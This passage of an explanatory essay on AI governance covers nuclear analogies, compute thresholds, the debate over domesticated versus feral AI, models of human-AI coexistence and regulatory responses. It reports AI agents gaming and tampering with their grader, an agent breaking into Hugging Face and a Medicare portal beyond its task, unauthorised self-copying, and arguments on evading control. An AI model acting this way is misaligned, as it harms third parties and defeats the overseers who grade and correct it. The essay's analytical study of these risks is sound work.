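A more serious difference is that the material needed for a given AI capability falls quickly. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from December 2025, estimates that reaching the same capability takes about six times less training compute each year. At that rate, if training a model takes 100,000 chips today, about 460 could train an equally capable one in the same time three years from now. The equivalent for nuclear weapons would be a drop from the 8 kilograms of plutonium needed for a first bomb to 37 grams. A correlation between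 compute and performance does not rule out this decline, because better methods let people do more with the same chips.

A fixed limit on chips would therefore soon miss models it was meant to cover. Maas cites American export rules from the 1990s for "high-performance computers", which set thresholds that took too little account of how fast computers were improving. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that they would then have to watch more and more chips.

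Inspectors can find a large data centre fairly easily because it needs a great deal of electricity, but finding out what its chips are doing is harder. Enriching uranium for weapons scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and Baker knows of no obvious equivalent for AI. Inspectors might need some access to the chips or software, which companies want to keep secret.

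Baker is nevertheless cautiously optimistic about inspecting chips, if engineers first develop secure and affordable ways to check them and governments start with a limited system that they can expand. He found that the strongest inspection systems for three kinds of nuclear treaty had no known major failures, although weaker early versions did. This is encouraging, but his record would not include undetected violations, so it may overstate how well the systems worked.

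The number of actors depends on which activity a government wants to control. Only a few organisations can train the most advanced models, and most of them are private companies. Private ownership doesn't rule out inspection, because nuclear inspectors already visit many privately owned power plants. But once a company releases a model for anyone to download, a treaty would have to cover everyone with suitable hardware.

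AI also has much more civilian value than nuclear technology. Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas AI is useful in almost every industry. A country can give up nuclear weapons and keep its power stations, but the same AI model may help one person design a drug and another plan a cyberattack, so restraint would mean giving up more civilian benefits. Horowitz and Kahn add that even a crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, while AI's military value usually rises gradually with its quality. Unless a dramatic breakthrough changes that, it is hard to say where a treaty should draw the line.

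The nuclear analogy is weakest when it comes to copying. A country that steals a bomb design still needs plutonium, but a trained model is a file that can be copied. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes that models spread cheaply once their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are released. According to Hatz, even *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a major defence of controlling chips, accepts that this risk has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine such controls. Encryption may be a better guide. Vermeer recounts that the American government tried and failed to restrict the spread of free encryption software. But running a model still takes chips, so controlling them could limit how many copies someone runs at once.

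Estimates of how fast AI methods improve differ widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues found a factor of three. The two studies cover different years and different stages of training, which may explain some of the gap. The compute needed halves about every seven and a half months at the lowest rate and about every two months at the highest. If harm grew that quickly, which nobody has shown, the control-theory limit of 1.44 doubling times would allow a lag of about 11 months at the lowest rate and 3 months at the highest.

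AI progress may also be speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. Nuclear inspection, by contrast, had about three decades to expand from covering research reactors in the 1960s to undeclared sites in the 1990s.

The nuclear analogy therefore supports some policies and not others. Governments could probably oversee the largest training runs by finding and counting the chips in large data centres, if they kept adjusting their thresholds. But they could not use chip controls to recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. Vermeer thinks a nuclear-style system might suit the kinds of AI that are very dangerous, need substantial resources and depend on physical assets that governments can monitor.

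Even this conclusion assumes that nuclear control worked because the material was scarce. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union were each vulnerable to the other's weapons and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. If that is right, counting chips would achieve little until the leading AI powers saw a similar benefit in restraint. Horowitz and Kahn prefer models such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel, but that analogy needs the same test.

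### What analogies are good for

Analogies are better at suggesting ideas than at proving them. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing a new compound, now known as meperidine, on mice and saw their tails curl into an S shape, an effect known only from morphine. The resemblance led him to guess that the compound might also relieve pain, but it took tests on animals and eventually people to show that it did.

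Hatz finds three uses for nuclear history that don't require AI to be very similar to nuclear technology. This history supplies concepts such as deterrence, provides warnings about approaches that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously. The Baruch Plan is one such warning, because rivals are unlikely to accept rules that seem to lock in one country's lead. Hatz also argues that finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is valuable in itself. For example, because the need for chips is shrinking, a fixed threshold would fail, but an adjustable one might do better.

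This favourable view partly reflects how Hatz chose the 43 works. Hatz included only works that drew on nuclear history to derive insights for AI, and excluded those that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory. Most of the scholars who wrote them had presumably already decided that the comparison was worth making. The review is good evidence of how scholars use the analogy but weaker evidence of how often it leads them to the right policy. A policymaker could also wrongly judge an ambitious proposal to be more realistic merely because someone once made a similar one.

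### What better evidence would look like

A stronger study would draw cases at random from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as every bill about a new technology that a legislature considered in 1950. Before looking at the results, researchers would write down what counts as an attempt to steer, when to measure its effect and how large an effect counts as success. Two people would code each case separately, and whoever judged whether an institution had a control point would not know how the case ended. Hiding the outcome would be impossible for the atomic bomb but feasible for hundreds of obscure products.

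The sample would have to be fairly large. If 2 out of 10 randomly chosen attempts succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent. With 20 successes out of 100, the range would narrow to about 13 to 29 per cent. The 43 works about nuclear weapons count as only one case, because they all draw on the same history.

To estimate what would have happened without each rule, which a random sample can't show, researchers could compare places that adopted the same rule at different times, as economists did with American seat belt laws. They could also make predictions about rules that are only now taking effect. Someone who believes that counting chips can slow the spread of dangerous AI could predict today how many organisations will have a given capability by 2030, with and without the policy, and state what number would disprove the idea.

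## The dispute over whether artificial intelligence is being domesticated

Some writers compare AI to a species that people are breeding rather than to a weapon. Farmers and herders changed wheat and pigs without knowing about genes. If AI companies are breeders in the same sense, people may be able to steer AI without fully understanding it. But if AI evolves more like a pest, attempts to control it could favour the versions that are hardest to control.

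### Does competition favour selfish AI?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition will subject AI to natural selection, which will favour selfish systems. He relied on three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals vary, their successors resemble them, and some variants spread more than others. Hendrycks thinks AI meets all three, because companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones and imitate whatever succeeds.

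He uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything. Suppose a company has two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other tied into its daily operations. The company is more likely to switch off the first, so the second survives and spreads, even if nobody wanted an AI that was hard to switch off. Similarly, an AI instructed not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one instructed never to break it, and may earn more for its owner.

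Hendrycks also notes that the engineers of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could inspect the rules it followed. Later systems learned from data, which made them more capable but harder to understand, and he expects competition to push developers further in this direction. His argument doesn't establish how strong this pressure will be. He accepts that Lewontin's conditions guarantee only some natural selection, and that its intensity depends on how fast AI adapts, how varied it is and how fiercely companies and countries compete.

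### Breeding as a less Darwinian process

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that Lewontin's conditions for selection are too weak to support Hendrycks's prediction that AI will become selfish. A dog breeder's kennel also meets them, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient because breeders rarely let an aggressive dog have puppies. Hendrycks shows that AI undergoes selection in a sense that includes breeding, but the selfishness he predicts is typical of selection without a breeder.

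Boudry and Friederich draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argued in 2009 that a process can be more or less Darwinian. He compared populations on several scales, such as how accurately parents pass on their traits and how much an individual's success depends on its own features rather than luck. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI is far from the most Darwinian cases. Companies borrow ideas from rivals, so lines of descent become tangled, and engineers make large, deliberate changes, whereas mutations in nature are mostly small and random. The most important difference, in their view, is that developers can select for what they want, while natural selection favours whatever reproduces.

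They answer the argument about competition with the example of aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators penalise unsafe airlines. Hendrycks also cites aviation, pointing to a 95 per cent fall in deaths on American commercial flights over 20 years, but uses it to argue for regulating AI before disasters happen. Both sides accept that competition can make a product safer if someone penalises unsafe companies. Penalising them is easier when the harm is obvious, as in a plane crash or a boiler explosion, than when it is hard to trace, as with lead in the air.

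Boudry and Friederich concede that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could breed AI to kill as people have bred fighting dogs. They also concede that AI could become feral if it began copying itself without human supervision. If such systems competed for computing power over many generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect them to develop the traits that Hendrycks fears.

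Their argument depends on defining domestication as control over reproduction. Lord and colleagues instead define it as evolution in response to a human-made environment, so they might count even an AI that copied itself freely between data centres as domesticated. Calling AI domesticated is therefore reassuring only if domestication implies control.

### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Tierra, a simulation from the early 1990s, was a small ecosystem in which short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasitic programs soon evolved that used other programs' code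 to reproduce. Tierra ran in isolation, so the parasites could not spread to other computers.

Müller and colleagues object that livestock are a poor guide to AI. People bred cattle for milk and sheep for wool, traits that don't help the animals escape. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, the trait that lets people control other species. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Müller and colleagues expect this selection to make AI better at deceiving people and escaping control. They also think AI could be dangerous long before it matches human intelligence, since even the rabies virus, which has no intelligence, manipulates mammals.

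AI may also evolve faster than living things because it can inherit what earlier systems learned. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes three processes: selection among existing AI systems, inheritance of learned improvements, and evolution in which AI agents direct the search for improvements. Boudry and Friederich would hardly call the third blind, but it might leave people with less control than blind selection would.

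Müller and colleagues conclude that human control over AI's reproduction must be "absolute and complete", because imperfect control favours whatever can escape it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. This standard is too strict. Cotton refuges slow resistance by letting some pests live, and control can stop something from spreading without being perfect. If a self-copying program makes an average of 0.8 lasting copies before someone deletes it, and its copies do the same, the line will average five programs in total, including the first, before it dies out. At 0.98 copies the average total is 50, and above one copy the population can keep growing. Each copy is another chance for a variant that is harder to delete to appear, so barely adequate control is much riskier than control with a wide margin.

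Boudry replied in July 2026 with a commentary condensed from his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. He agrees that an ecosystem scenario would be dangerous but thinks it is further away than Müller and colleagues suggest. They had written that some methods of developing AI, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, were "edging closer" to such a scenario. The Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly rewrites its own code and tests the new versions. Boudry objects that people chose the programming tests that largely determine which versions reproduce. That makes it a breeder scenario, although a test can still favour behaviour that its designers didn't want, such as cheating.

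### Many breeders

Boudry quotes an objection from Müller and colleagues that he and Friederich had assumed central control. Anyone can copy and modify a released model, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread, and Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than animal husbandry. Boudry replies that domestication has usually had many breeders, such as the thousands of people who made their own decisions about medieval crops and dogs. He argues that different preferences among the people selecting AI systems make it less likely that all AI will evolve towards one dangerous type.

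Both sides have a point, because having many breeders reduces the risk that all AI becomes selfish but increases the risk that some of it becomes feral. Feral pigs became a problem in the United States even though most farmers were not careless. Similarly, if 1,000 groups are breeding AI and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of releasing a version that copies itself without supervision, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 63 per cent.

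Müller and colleagues add that even if developers select for docility, social media platforms may select for engagement and criminals for the ability to attack. Boudry calls this ordinary human wrongdoing, like designing cigarettes to be addictive. The distinction matters because a government can fine a company that profits from addiction but may find no owner to fine when a program copies itself.

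### Testing behaviour without understanding its causes

In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even breeding under human control can go wrong. As AI becomes more complex, people can judge it only by its behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to rule out. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this is probably true and somewhat risky, but points out that people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics or how embryos develop.

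Dog breeders, however, could learn from their mistakes because one bad dog does limited damage. Ruling out rare failures in advance takes an enormous number of tests. If an AI system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 uses. If people use it a million times a day, that still allows almost a thousand failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same in tests as in real use, unlike Volkswagen's diesel cars, which were programmed to pollute less when tested.

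### Does greater ability bring resistance to control?

Boudry's best-known counterexample is the chess computer. Chess programs now play far better than any human champion and are no harder to control than they were decades ago. In his view, a drive for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. But a chess program can only choose moves, so the example is weak evidence about AI agents that write code and use the internet.

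*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a more relevant case. In a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents directed much of their activity towards understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No long process of natural selection produced this behaviour. Boudry could consistently say that the agents had no drives of their own, since he thinks language models only appear to deceive because they imitate human writing, but this would make little difference to Hugging Face.

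In their argument about natural selection, Boudry and Friederich deliberately set aside instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and keep itself running. That concern would remain even if they are right that breeding doesn't favour selfishness.

People did breed some animals for controllability, which also weakens the objection about livestock. Belyaev's team selected foxes for tameness alone, and AI developers similarly train their systems to follow instructions. The important question is whether selection for obedience can keep up with selection for ability. Müller and colleagues think usefulness and controllability conflict, which is plausible because an assistant that asks permission at every step is safer but saves its user less time. Neither side offers measurements of how this trade-off changes as AI improves.

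### If AI became feral

Müller and colleagues report that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation. They regard this as a possible route to the ecosystem scenario, although the copying didn't result from evolution.

Boudry expects that feral AI would lead to an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a true catastrophe. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, though in 2019 Ben Scheele and colleagues linked a fungal disease to the presumed extinction of 90 amphibian species. Boudry notes that our ancestors wiped out several large animals, but he expects people would have well-behaved AI to help them against the feral kind.

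Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that people who apply the principle tend to ignore the benefits they give up, and he blames it for air-pollution deaths that more nuclear power would have prevented. Yet he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI. Both sides therefore support the most important measure, and their dispute is mainly about how urgent the danger is.

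A ban needs a way to tell which systems it covers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking five things:

- whether a system can create copies of itself
- whether its copies keep its instructions, memories or tools
- whether these can change
- whether anything makes some variants more successful than others
- what access the system has to the outside world

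They would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of each system's ancestry, and bar agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision.

Most of these thresholds are yes-or-no rules. A more literal threshold would be the average number of lasting copies a system makes without human help, since its population can keep growing only if that number is above one. Researchers might estimate it on a sealed network, but the result might not hold on the internet. Records of ancestry also depend on developers being willing to keep them, so they would work better for large companies than for people who modify released models at home.

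### When people and technology depend on each other

The relationship between two species depends on more than control over reproduction. In *The Coevolution* (2020), the computer scientist Edward Lee argued that people design technology less deliberately than they suppose, and that people and digital technology shape each other's development. For example, people's searches improve a search engine, and the search engine changes what people bother to remember. This coevolution is cultural, since human genes have had no time to respond to computers.

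In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue that people and AI could become so interdependent that natural selection would act on the combination. Something similar happened when ancient microbes merged to form the complex cells that make up our bodies. According to an earlier paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, people and their AI devices would have to affect each other's success, and parents would have to pass the contents of their devices on to their children's devices.

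The second condition seems hard to meet while a few companies update the same models for everyone. A child who inherited a parent's assistant might find that an update had replaced most of what made it distinctive. Even if such a combination evolved, it might not be good for people. The microbes that became part of complex cells, for example, lost the ability to live on their own.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues worry more about institutions than about evolution. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), they argued that economies, states and cultures serve people largely because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can replace people in most of these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve them. People could then lose influence without any AI rebelling, and losing it in one area could lead to losing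 it in another. For example, a company that no longer needs workers could spend its profits lobbying for laws that favour it.

Countries with large oil revenues offer a partial comparison. Their governments depend less on taxes from citizens, and some are very unaccountable. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, perhaps because its democratic institutions were already strong. Strong institutions might similarly keep serving people they no longer need, if people set up the right controls beforehand.

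One objection to Kulveit and colleagues is that losing relative power need not make people poorer. Britain produced about 9 per cent of the world's output in 1870 and produces less than 3 per cent today, yet its people are several times richer. If AI made an economy ten times larger while people's share of income fell from 60 to 10 per cent, their income would still rise by two thirds. The objection is right that disempowerment and poverty are different, but Britain's people became richer while keeping control of their own government. People who had lost that control would depend on others' goodwill to remain well off, and could do little if it ended.

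### A model of governed coexistence

Several papers in 2026 turned such ideas into mathematical models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), for example, describes how AI might change human reasoning and knowledge. The two models below deal more directly with control. Neither uses field data on how people and AI have affected each other, so their results follow from their assumptions and are not forecasts.

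*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) assumes that people and AI each gain from what the other supplies, that conflict harms both, and that governance restrains AI's development. Its coexistence score rises with safety, mutual benefit, reversibility and AI development, and falls with conflict. The model also assumes that society always moves towards a higher score. This is a strong assumption, because real societies often move the other way.

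Chakraborty proves that society will settle into the same stable state from any starting point if the restraining forces, including governance, are stronger than the mutual benefit. A version with one variable shows why:

*x′ = b − ax − νx³*

Here *b* is outside support, *ν* limits runaway growth, and *a* is the strength of restraint minus the strength of mutual benefit. If *a* is positive, *x* always ends up at the same value, but if *a* is negative, the final value can depend on where *x* starts. For example, when *a* is −1, *ν* is 1 and *b* is 0, *x* settles at 1 from any positive start and at −1 from any negative one.

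Chakraborty then simulated a simplified society from 1,225 starting points. About 52 per cent led to coexistence, 41 per cent to domination by AI and 7 per cent to a state with little benefit for anyone. Domination was more common when AI was highly developed at the start. These percentages aren't probabilities, because nobody knows where a real society would lie among the starting points.

In the standard case, the coexistence score was 0.991 out of 1. It fell to 0.320 without governance and to 0.352 with strict governance. The low score under strict governance is partly a matter of definition, because the score counts AI development as part of coexistence and strict governance slows that development. Strict governance prevented domination as well as moderate governance did, though conflict was higher.

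### When would natural selection favour helpful AI?

Lo and Zhao ask whether AI that helps people could outcompete AI that doesn't. In their model, a lineage is a group of AI copies that share software and infrastructure. Each copy either puts all its resources into making more copies or spends a fraction *c* of them on helping people. Each cycle of training and deployment has a probability *p* of a failure that hits every copy in the lineage, such as a power shortage or a software fault. People restore helpful copies with probability *s* and unhelpful ones with probability 1 − *s*.

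Helping people then works like insurance. An unhelpful lineage grows faster in normal times, but if people restore only helpful copies, the first failure wipes it out. Suppose a share *f* of the copies are helpful, each copy normally leaves *m* successors, and people's help after a failure is worth *h* successors to each copy they restore. If people never make mistakes and AI cannot restore itself, the lineage's average growth rate is

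*p ln(fh) + (1 − p) ln(m(1 − cf))*

Setting the slope to zero gives *f* = *p/c*. With a 2 per cent chance of failure and a 5 per cent penalty for helping, natural selection favours a lineage in which 40 per cent of copies are helpful.

Mistakes by people and self-restoration by AI both reduce this share. If AI's ability to restore itself is *q* times people's ability to restore it, the general result is

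*f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + q)/(2s − 1)*

for any *s* above one half, with *f* limited to values from 0 to 1. The table uses the same chance of failure and cost of helping as before.

| Helpful copies that people restore (*s*) | AI's ability to restore itself, compared with people's (*q*) | Helpful share (*f*) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 40% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | None | 28% |
| 90% | 20% | 3% |
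| 75% | None | 0% |

Dependence on people is therefore not enough to make AI helpful. In the last row, AI cannot recover without people, but people restore unhelpful copies so often that helping is not worthwhile for the AI.

Regular rewards work much better than rescue after a failure. If people reward helpful copies in normal times with the same 90 per cent accuracy, a reward worth 6.25 per cent of a copy's normal growth is enough to make the whole lineage helpful. Soybeans similarly supply more oxygen to nodules that provide nitrogen.

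The formulas assume that each copy acts independently, but copies of one model may all act alike, in which case a lineage cannot benefit from a mixture. With the numbers in the table and no self-restoration, the lineage would then become entirely helpful if *s* were above about 92.5 per cent and entirely unhelpful if it were below. A small decline in people's accuracy could therefore have a very large effect.

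AI may also be somewhat helpful but not helpful enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI increases human population growth, unhelpful AI reduces it, and both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant. If the two effects are equally strong and only 40 per cent of AI is helpful, AI does people more harm than good. But if AI cannot restore itself, it weakens as the human population shrinks, and in the model it then cannot drive people to extinction.

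People may stop checking which AI is helpful, because those who check bear the burden while everyone shares the benefit. Host control disappeared in Sharp and Foster's model for a similar reason. Weak penalties don't deter unhelpful AI, and very strong ones can make evasion, or merely appearing helpful, more successful than helping. Even if restrictions make AI helpful, the effect fades after they end unless people keep rewarding helpful behaviour.

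## How public institutions have kept pace with artificial intelligence since 2025

Governments have had to deal with AI agents that broke into computers and driverless cars that drove into roadworks. Some authorities responded within days, while others have put off their main rules until 2027 or later.

### Chips, test scores and better methods

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing power added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, which is 2.5-fold growth a year. It grew faster in 2023, about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT.

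AI capability has been improving faster, as measured by Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Epoch found that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026. Because the scale has no natural zero, a score 13 per cent higher doesn't mean the newer model is 13 per cent more capable, and the index can't be used to calculate a doubling time.

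In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in AI capability to algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

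The 10^26 figure is awkward for laws that identify risky models by the computing power used to train them. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so most of those Claude models would fall below its threshold. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an anonymous writer on the forum LessWrong called the figure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, because smaller, unmonitored clusters could soon be enough. A commenter pointed out that the claim covers only most of the models, so the largest may have needed more.

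### The European Union's timetable

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. The main duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. National Law Review reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to the law firm Cooley. Duties for AI built into products such as medical devices will follow in 2028.

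The law entered into force in August 2024, and the duties begin 40 months later, in December 2027. If the computing power the industry adds each quarter keeps doubling every nine months, it will be about 22 times as large by then. It would have been about six times as large on the original date, so the postponement multiplies the increase by about 3.4.

This doesn't mean AI will be 22 times as dangerous. Many chips run existing models for more customers, which may do no extra harm. A biased hiring program harms more people when more employers use it, however many chips other companies buy. Better methods and stolen models can also make AI more dangerous than computing power suggests. We also can't apply the control-theory limit on delay, because nobody has a reliable doubling time for the harm from high-risk AI.

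The European Commission argued for postponement because companies needed detailed technical standards that were not ready. That is a fair reason to delay a duty that companies could not yet interpret, but the delay leaves job applicants without the Act's protection for another 16 months. They still have some protection from European anti-discrimination laws, which already apply to employers who use AI.

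The same amendment contains a much quicker response to a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the start of 2026, people used it to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, from 2 December 2026 the amendment prohibits AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, or material depicting child sexual abuse. The ban takes effect about eleven months after the scandal. The harm was obvious, and a ban on one kind of product needs fewer technical standards than a rule about how to test every hiring program.

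### Three months to learn of a break-in

In June 2026 OpenAI was running an AI agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

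Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. The table is calculated from its dates.

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the break-in on 19 June to OpenAI's internal record of it | up to 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | at least 29 |
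| From the email to the prime minister's office hearing of it | 9 |

About 83 of the 92 days therefore passed before OpenAI told anyone in the Australian government. The company found the break-in while searching through billions of past agent runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, and admitted that it should have shared its first findings sooner. OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for public tips that staff checked once a day.

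The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* finds the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but it also criticises the government. Officials had well-tested procedures for malicious attacks but none designed for an incident like this one. They treated it as a technical fault at first, and few people considered what it meant for policy.

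Australia could repair its own website, but it had no right to inspect the agent and no OpenAI licence to revoke. The review recommends that the government consider requiring companies to report AI incidents by a deadline. A deadline of three days after discovery would have saved about 26 of the 92 days. The longest delay came before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done, and only better monitoring inside the company could have shortened it.

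The review also suggests encouraging AI companies to do more research and training in Australia, to give the government more leverage over them. This might work, but ministers could be reluctant to use that leverage against companies that had brought jobs and investment. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government announced a tougher approach in November, with a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

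### Changing a permit that already exists

California acted much faster against Waymo, the driverless taxi company. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered a closed section of freeway near Burlingame where people were working. The next day, another tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The department did this without a new law, by adding the restriction to permits that Waymo already held, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

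The DMV looks slower if we count from the first warning. Waymo cars had also driven into freeway roadworks on 18 May, almost six months before the order. Waymo stopped its freeway rides and updated the cars' software during a six-week recall. By the end of July it was preparing to return to Bay Area freeways (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). The November incidents showed that the update had not solved the problem. A permit let the DMV respond again when the first remedy failed, much as the Montreal Protocol let governments tighten limits that had proved too weak.

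The order's effects reached beyond California. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Its cars continued to carry passengers on city streets. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its system reliably detects roadworks and emergency vehicles. This pushes the company to change the technology, because moving the cars elsewhere would not satisfy the DMV. The department has given no date for a decision.

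Waymo says its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. If that advantage also holds on freeways, the ban could cause injuries by sending passengers back to ordinary cars. But an average over all of Waymo's driving is weak evidence of the danger to someone repairing a closed freeway at night. The DMV also had reason to act before anyone was hurt, because the same mistake had happened repeatedly.

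### Local votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in the United States sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. The measures would restrict construction, and opponents of data centres complained mainly about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

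The voters could control how land was used. A town worried about its water supply can get everything it wants by making a developer build elsewhere. But the vote doesn't change the models that the data centre would have run, and people in the town can still use those models, or be harmed by them, over the internet.

Enough local refusals could slow AI by making sites scarce and expensive, but there is no clear sign of this yet. Epoch AI has found some evidence that growth in computing power slowed further after 2024, but the result is not statistically significant, and the slowdown may be a lull between generations of chips.

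### Calls to slow down

None of these measures aimed to slow the development of more capable models, but in October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and democratic governments to help set the pace. He also wanted the United States to seek an understanding with China while keeping its export controls.

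*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. Amodei argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that a pause would give up great benefits. He instead outlined a law that would require risk assessments, tests, audits and resident evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of the most advanced work. By then Anthropic had begun working with resident evaluators. Amodei also welcomed both a White House accord that called for similar steps across the industry and American efforts to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

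Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leading company may gain if everyone slows down, because its rivals are less likely to catch up. Amodei's stake in the proposal doesn't make it wrong, but it is a good reason to have someone outside the industry set and enforce the limits. Support was not limited to the leading company, as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, also responded favourably.

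### What would a speed limit measure?

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed "common limits" that each company would promise not to cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He would base them partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan welcomes the idea but warns that this measure does not cover the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A company could keep its loss above the agreed limit and still produce a much more capable model.

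In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose instead that companies move computing power out of research that makes models more capable. In their example, such research falls from 66 per cent of a company's computing power to 20 per cent, and serving customers takes 51 per cent. They accept that companies could manipulate a simple system of records, but think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

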